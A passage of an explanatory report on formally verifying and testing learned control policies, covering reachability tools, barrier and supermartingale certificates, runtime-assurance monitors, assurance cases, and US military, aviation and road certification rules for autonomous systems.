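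These errors can grow quickly. Suppose the car starts between 40 and 60 metres from the obstacle, and each second its policy sets its speed to a quarter of the remaining distance. After four seconds, it is between 12.7 and 19 metres away. A tool that tracks the ranges of distance and speed separately does not account for the car being slower when it is closer. In the first second, it subtracts the 15 metres covered at the highest speed from the shortest distance, 40 metres, and gets 25 metres, although the true minimum is 30. After four seconds, its distance range runs from −8.6 to 40.2 metres, which includes a collision that cannot happen.

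Such a result is inconclusive and does not mean that the system is unsafe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a tool called CLIPPER that can track how variables relate across steps and splits the sets into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. CLIPPER solved ten of 12 standard problems, including every one solved by any of the five other tools in the comparison. The table shows six of the 12.

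| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved in 79 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Computed the sets in 15 seconds, but the property is false |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Inconclusive |

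Each extra state variable multiplies the number of pieces. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 pieces, and halving them again gives 16.8 million. Each extra step adds another copy of the network to the calculation and lets more error build up. The docking problem has only four variables, so the number of variables isn't the only obstacle. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by combining this forward analysis with a backward one.

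The comparison used versions of these systems that move in discrete steps. Akinwande and colleagues caution that a tool that does well on continuous motion may not do as well on discrete steps, because the two versions behave differently.

### Can a certificate cover unlimited time?

A reachability proof ends at its last step. A barrier function can show that a system stays safe indefinitely, without computing where it goes. It is a function $h$ that gives each state a number, and the states with $h(x) \geq 0$ form a set $C$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the main condition. For a policy $\pi$ and some constant $\alpha > 0$,

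$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \geq -\alpha\,h(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in C,$$

where $f$ is now the rate at which the state changes. The set $C$ must also contain no unsafe states. If both conditions hold, $h$ can never fall faster than $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts in $C$ stays there.

For the car, $h = d$ does not work. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no amount of braking can save it. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

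$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{5}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. Every state with $h \geq 0$ leaves enough room to stop.

Suppose the policy holds the car's speed, which is never more than 20, until the obstacle is 45 metres away, and then brakes fully. While the car brakes, $u = -5$ and $h$ does not change. Before that, $h$ falls at rate $v$. At a speed of 20, $h$ is at least $45 - 40 = 5$, so with $\alpha = 4$ the condition allows $h$ to fall at a rate of at least 20, and the policy passes. At lower speeds $h$ falls more slowly and the condition allows a faster fall, so the policy passes there too. If the policy waited until 35 metres to brake, it would fail for any $\alpha$, because at 40 metres and full speed $h$ would be zero and still falling.

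If some available action satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function. This shows that a safe action always exists, but not that the policy will choose it.

For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network as $h$ and then try to prove that it meets the conditions. A verifier divides the states into boxes and computes a lower bound on the condition in each. If the bound is too low to settle a box, the verifier splits the box and tries again. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) identifies network size and the number of state variables as the two bottlenecks. In the 2026 competition, the safety certificates came from control tasks with two to six state variables, and the proofs had to cover the whole state space. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving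 six certificates valid and six invalid.

An ordinary barrier function does not allow for random events that make some failures unavoidable. A supermartingale certificate instead limits the probability of failure. It is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failed state, and does not rise on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\right] \leq V(s_t)$$

The probability of ever failing is then at most $V(s_0)$. For the delivery drone on its direct route, $V$ can be the exact chance of running out of charge, which starts at 1.6%. After one move, there is a 90% probability that the air was still and $V$ is 0.9%, and a 10% probability that a gust held the drone in place and $V$ is 8.1%. The weighted average is again 1.6%. A real system needs only an upper estimate that satisfies the same conditions. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) links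 these certificates to the value functions used in reinforcement learning.

### Does certified robustness protect against an opponent?

Certified robustness is a proof that small errors in an observation $o$ cannot change a policy's action:

$$\pi(o + \delta) = \pi(o) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

For the car, this could mean that an error of up to a metre in the distance reading never changes whether it brakes. The proof does not show that the decision is right, because a policy that never brakes is also robust in this sense.

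It also does not protect against a legal but unexpected move, because such a move changes the real situation, which the policy may observe accurately. KataGo received the exact position of every stone and still lost to the ring attack.

A proof can cover an opponent if the property holds for every action the opponent might take. Suppose the obstacle is another car, also travelling at 20 metres per second, that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop and the policy's car needs 40, so a gap of 15 metres is enough if the policy's car starts braking at the same moment. The gap would have to be 40 metres if the other car could stop instantly, and the policy's car could hardly move at all if a pedestrian could step out anywhere. The designers have to decide which actions to allow for, and the proof doesn't cover any others.

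### How does runtime assurance work?

Runtime assurance doesn't require a proof about the learned policy. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design in which a monitor chooses between an untrusted high-performance controller and a simple safe controller. Engineers originally used this design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

In the braking example, the safe controller just brakes fully. Suppose the monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds and the policy could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared in between. The monitor lets the policy act only if the car could still stop after the worst command it might give:

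$$d - \left(0.1\,v + 0.015\right) \geq \frac{(v + 0.3)^2}{10}$$

At 20 metres per second, this requires at least 43.2 metres, about three more than the stopping distance.

Shielding applies the same idea to individual actions, blocking any that could lead out of the safe set. A safety filter adjusts the policy's action as little as possible. With the barrier function above and $\alpha = 4$, the filter limits the car's acceleration to

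$$u \leq 5\left(\frac{4h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 metres per second, the car may hold its speed when it is 45 metres from the obstacle. At 42 metres it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A filter intervenes more gently than a switch, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters can cause chattering, or rapid back-and-forth corrections.

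All these designs are attractive because the safety argument does not depend on the policy. If the measurements and the model are correct, the car will not hit the obstacle even if its policy chooses commands at random. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that developers could therefore retrain or replace the policy without repeating the argument. This matters because developers update learned policies much faster than anyone can recertify a whole system. According to the paper, however, a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions for reusing the argument.

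### What still needs testing?

If the monitor's distance sensor reads 10 metres too far, the backup starts braking no more than 33 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at over 8 metres per second. Designers can add a margin for sensor errors, but testers still have to find out how large those errors get. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) adds such a margin for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, taking 0.57 milliseconds per step instead of 0.47.

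Deliberate interference with a runtime monitor is harder to allow for than random errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) notes that earlier work treats the monitor's mistakes as random, with rates that engineers can measure. The paper examines whether a monitor can apply its switching rule at all when an attacker has altered its measurements.

The model of the environment also needs testing. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it would hit the obstacle at almost 12 metres per second. If another vehicle cut in and stopped 30 metres ahead, the car would hit it at 10 metres per second even on a dry road. Neither crash would contradict the proof, because each scenario violates one of the proof's assumptions.

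Assuming wet brakes at all times would make the backup take over at about 71 metres instead of 43. Most of its interventions on dry roads would then be needless, and sudden braking can be dangerous in traffic. Jäger and colleagues' system instead calculates its safe region from current conditions, and it stayed safe in their tests when they introduced faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes other designs that reduce needless interventions by letting the trusted and untrusted parts share information.

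Testers also need to check whether the policy completes its task, because a car can avoid every collision by staying parked. A monitor that intervenes constantly may prevent even a capable policy from finishing. Testers should run these tests with the monitor attached, because its interventions can put the policy in situations that did not occur in training.

Runtime protection can depend heavily on unproved parts. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tested a learned barrier on a simulated quadrotor, and the barrier met its condition in at least 99% of the states checked. With the barrier's filter alone, the quadrotor still collided in five of 576 runs, by at most 6.6 centimetres. It had no collisions with a further check and an emergency brake, but neither of these had a certificate.

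Runtime assurance can still greatly reduce testing. Suppose the requirement is fewer than one collision in 100,000 trips. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trips without a collision. Testers could instead show that the policy needs rescuing on fewer than one trip in 100, and that the monitor and backup fail in fewer than one rescue in 1,000. With 97.5% confidence in each claim, this takes about 370 ordinary trips without a rescue and 3,700 staged rescues without a failure, roughly a seventieth of the runs. After retraining the policy, developers might have to repeat only the 370 trips.

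How much testing this saves depends on how well the staged rescues represent real ones. A retrained policy might need rescuing in new kinds of situations, and an opponent might choose the situations that the monitor handles badly.

### Can every goal be written as a safe set?

The case for runtime assurance is strongest when engineers can describe the danger in quantities they can measure and have a simple backup that avoids it. Braking meets both conditions, as do many limits on aircraft, such as those the safety software enforced on the X-62A. In these cases, runtime assurance may make it feasible to certify a policy that nobody can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of runtime assurance as limiting what the learned controller may do, not making the controller verifiable.

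Guaranteeing a win can be impractical or impossible. A safe set for Go would contain only positions from which some known backup program always wins, and finding them would mean solving much of the game. In missile defence, if the defender has two interceptors that each work 70% of the time, no backup can stop both of two incoming missiles more than 49% of the time. A supermartingale certificate could quantify that risk but not reduce it.

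In cyber defence, a monitor could prevent a policy from shutting down an essential server. It could not guarantee that attackers stay out, because no known backup controller can do that. Disconnecting every machine might stop an attack over the network, but it would also stop the work the network supports.

For policies that face opponents, runtime assurance can replace some of the testing of safety limits, but not the testing of how well the policy competes. Runtime assurance can also create a new weakness. If an opposing pilot knows that a jet's monitor always makes it pull up at a certain altitude, the pilot can plan for that maneuver. Testers should therefore train attackers against the policy and its monitor together. An attacker trained against the policy alone might rely on mistakes that the monitor would prevent, and could not learn to exploit the monitor.

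## What do certification rules ask of learned policies today?

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the main US military manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It focuses on supervised learning, which it describes as the most mature area. The Department of Defense plans to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded methods mature.

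By July 2026 it had not done so. The department now also calls itself the Department of War. Its public list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as recent as 10 July but still gives the manual's original date of 9 December 2024 and shows no changes to it.

Despite the exclusion, learned policies must still be tested under the department's general rules, but testers have no official procedure written for them. This is a problem for systems that combine several models. Suppose a military drone has a camera network trained on labeled photographs and a reinforcement learning policy that acts on the network's output. The manual's procedures cover the camera network but not the policy, although many failures will come from the way the two interact.

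To cover policies, the manual would need changes to its metrics and test data as well as removal of the exclusion. Its metrics include accuracy, precision and recall, which require a right answer for each input. It also calls for an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions and stays hidden from the developers. For a policy, the nearest equivalent would be a hidden set of starting states, environment settings and opponents. Testers would also have to train some opponents after receiving the final policy, because opponents prepared in advance cannot exploit weaknesses specific to it. The manual already tells testers to seek contracts that give them access to the developers' trained models and training methods, which would help with this.

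A programme manager could apply other parts of the manual to a reinforcement learning system as they stand, without waiting for the update. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain a model and which tests they will repeat afterwards. Each programme needs criteria that trigger new testing once the system is in service. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the system's data and to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

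### What do the guidebooks add?

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems discusses reinforcement learning but leaves a more complete treatment to future releases, "as needed" for emerging military uses. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer edition, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the log omits a related guidebook from September 2025.

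The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically and independently, whether their decisions come from machine learning or from complex rules written by people. It recommends methods including adversarial testing, runtime assurance, continuous testing and certification for particular tasks. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, subjective or impossible to test. The guidebook states that it is not a directive, so developers can depart from its advice without breaking a rule.

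### What must an autonomous weapon show?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has the strictest requirements of these documents about opponents. It applies to weapons regardless of how their software was developed. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the engagement or ask an operator for further input.

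This wording fits the evidence from games, where a policy that beat every ordinary opponent could still lose to one trained to beat it. A win rate against a fixed set of simulated enemies would therefore be poor evidence that a weapon meets the requirement. The directive's policy does not specify how much confidence is enough, but it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

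An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons exempt from this approval include those that an operator supervises while they defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles, but these must still go through the required testing.

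The three documents leave some learned policies with little specific coverage:

| Military use of a reinforcement learning policy | Manual 5000.101 | Directive 3000.09 | September 2025 guidebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone that selects its own targets | Excludes the policy | Requires testing and senior approval | Covers it |
| Supervised missile defence of a base | Excludes the policy | Requires testing but not senior approval | Covers it |
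| Unarmed supply drone | Excludes the policy | Does not apply | Covers it |
| Cyber defender | Excludes the policy | Does not apply | Does not cover it |

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A retrained policy may use the same code and still behave differently, so someone has to judge whether the difference is large enough to require new approval. This clause does not apply when an enemy finds a new countermeasure against an unchanged weapon, but the directive separately requires officials to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing.

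These requirements may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the updated directive should define autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets and directs other systems to strike them. This would make clear that the directive covers a learned policy that assigns drones to targets but does not fly them.

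Congress may also add requirements. The Senate bill *S. 4697* (2026) covers design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports progress on legislation in the same area.

### Has the military fixed the problems found in 2023?

In 2023, the National Academies criticised the Air Force's separate test phases and found that it had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. They recommended that the Air Force put a senior officer or civilian in charge of improving how it tests these systems.

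Since then, continuous testing has become department-wide policy for some kinds of AI. The manual requires operational testing to keep pace with a model's development and to continue while the system is in use. For reinforcement learning, however, most of the material on such testing is still advice. The published rules also do not show how often programmes carry out the testing described in them.

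The White House memorandum could narrow this gap. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It does not mention reinforcement learning, but its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a policy that had passed tests only in familiar conditions would not meet it. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, so testers may have to produce more evidence in less time.

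### What do aviation and road rules require?

In civil aviation, too, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later. It also assumed that training ends before approval, which ruled out systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first formal AI proposals. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began their joint standard on machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, with a narrower scope that covered only supervised learning completed before approval.

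Road rules depend less on how developers trained the software. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents and tests on tracks and public roads. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring of vehicles in use. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The federal government does not approve driving software before release, but it requires reports of certain crashes and can investigate defects.

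The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the $3/p$ rule, showing this with 95% confidence from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. No manufacturer could do this before launch, so manufacturers have to combine driving with other evidence to make the case for approval.

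### How does an assurance case work?

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into supporting claims and links each of those to evidence or a stated assumption. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this method, much as Sparrow and colleagues did in 2018.

Suppose the delivery drone now carries nine units of charge, and its frozen policy always takes the direct route, which is four squares long. The operator claims that fewer than one flight in 10,000 will lose the drone. If each move has an independent one-in-ten chance of being blocked by a gust, the drone runs out of charge only when gusts block at least six of its nine moves. This happens about once in 15,600 flights, so the claim appears to hold with some margin.

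| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets the target in simulation | 64 losses in a million simulated flights | Small, since the true simulated rate is probably below one in 12,700 |
| The simulated wind matches the real wind | Gusts on 100 of 1,000 logged moves | Large |
| Each drone carries the tested policy | A software check before every flight | Small while the policy stays frozen |
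| Nobody deliberately blocks the drone | None | Depends on who would gain from blocking it |

In ordinary use, the main claim's greatest weakness is the wind. The claim fails if the chance of a gust is above about 10.8%, and 1,000 logged moves are too few to rule out a chance as high as 11.7%. At 11.7%, the operator would lose a drone about once in 6,400 flights.

A longer log would narrow that range but could still miss a more serious problem. Suppose gusts block 20% of moves on one day in ten and 8.9% on the other days. The average is still 10%, but the loss rate rises to about one in 3,000 flights, because most losses happen on the windy days. The simulator treats every gust as independent, so it has no windy days. Another million simulated flights would therefore strengthen only the claim that already has the best evidence.

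Writing the argument down can lead to a practical remedy, such as grounding the drones on windy days. The loss rate on the remaining days is about one in 30,000, so the claim holds with that restriction. In a contested area, the operator would also need evidence about deliberate interference, such as the loss rate against the best attacker testers could train.

Doubts also add up across a case. If each of four supporting claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%.

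The main objection to assurance cases is that developers usually write their own and want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports the conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They missed serious fire hazards. Independent reviewers can reduce this risk if they have enough time and access to challenge the argument. For a learned policy, they should be able to run new tests as well as read the developers' results.

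### Should approval come before use, or in stages?

Requiring approval before use is most attractive when a failure could kill people or when there is no safe way to begin with a small deployment. A missile defence system, for example, may face its first real attack at full scale. Requiring approval also makes named officials accountable for a particular version of the system under stated conditions.

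Its disadvantage is that the approved version can quickly become outdated. If a review takes six months and the developers retrain every month, the approved policy is six versions behind when it enters service. Strict approval can also delay repairs. KataGo's developers could train it against a known attack with little computation, but a military programme might have to choose between fielding a similar repair quickly and waiting for a review.

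With staged fielding, the operator starts with a small number of uses under tight limits and expands as evidence accumulates. After $n$ independent flights without a loss, the loss rate is probably below $3/n$. If the next stage has $m$ flights under the same conditions, the expected number of losses is then at most about

$$\frac{3m}{n}.$$

After 300 flights, an operator who flies 3,000 more risks up to about 30 expected losses, while one who flies only 300 more risks about three. If the operator doubles the total at each stage, it takes seven more stages to reach the 30,000 flights that would support a loss rate below one in 10,000. Stopping at the first loss limits the damage further, unless several drones are in the air and fail together.

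CSIS argues that the United States should experiment with autonomy in its own military exercises now and expand it progressively, because Russia is learning from each use of autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its evidence for urgency is mixed, since it also acknowledges that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on individual drones. But exercises are a sensible place to begin, because they test the system in real weather with real equipment, and the organisers can let skilled opponents face the same frozen policy repeatedly.

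Early deployment reveals less about how a policy will perform against enemies. An opponent who finds a weakness during a small trial has good reason not to exploit it until the system is widely used. The trial may also help opponents by letting them record how the policy behaves. A record of safe flights can justify more flights in similar conditions, but not a move from peacetime patrols to combat.

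The two approaches can work together. Officials can approve a policy for one task and area, set in advance the evidence needed to expand its use, and specify what would make them restrict it again.
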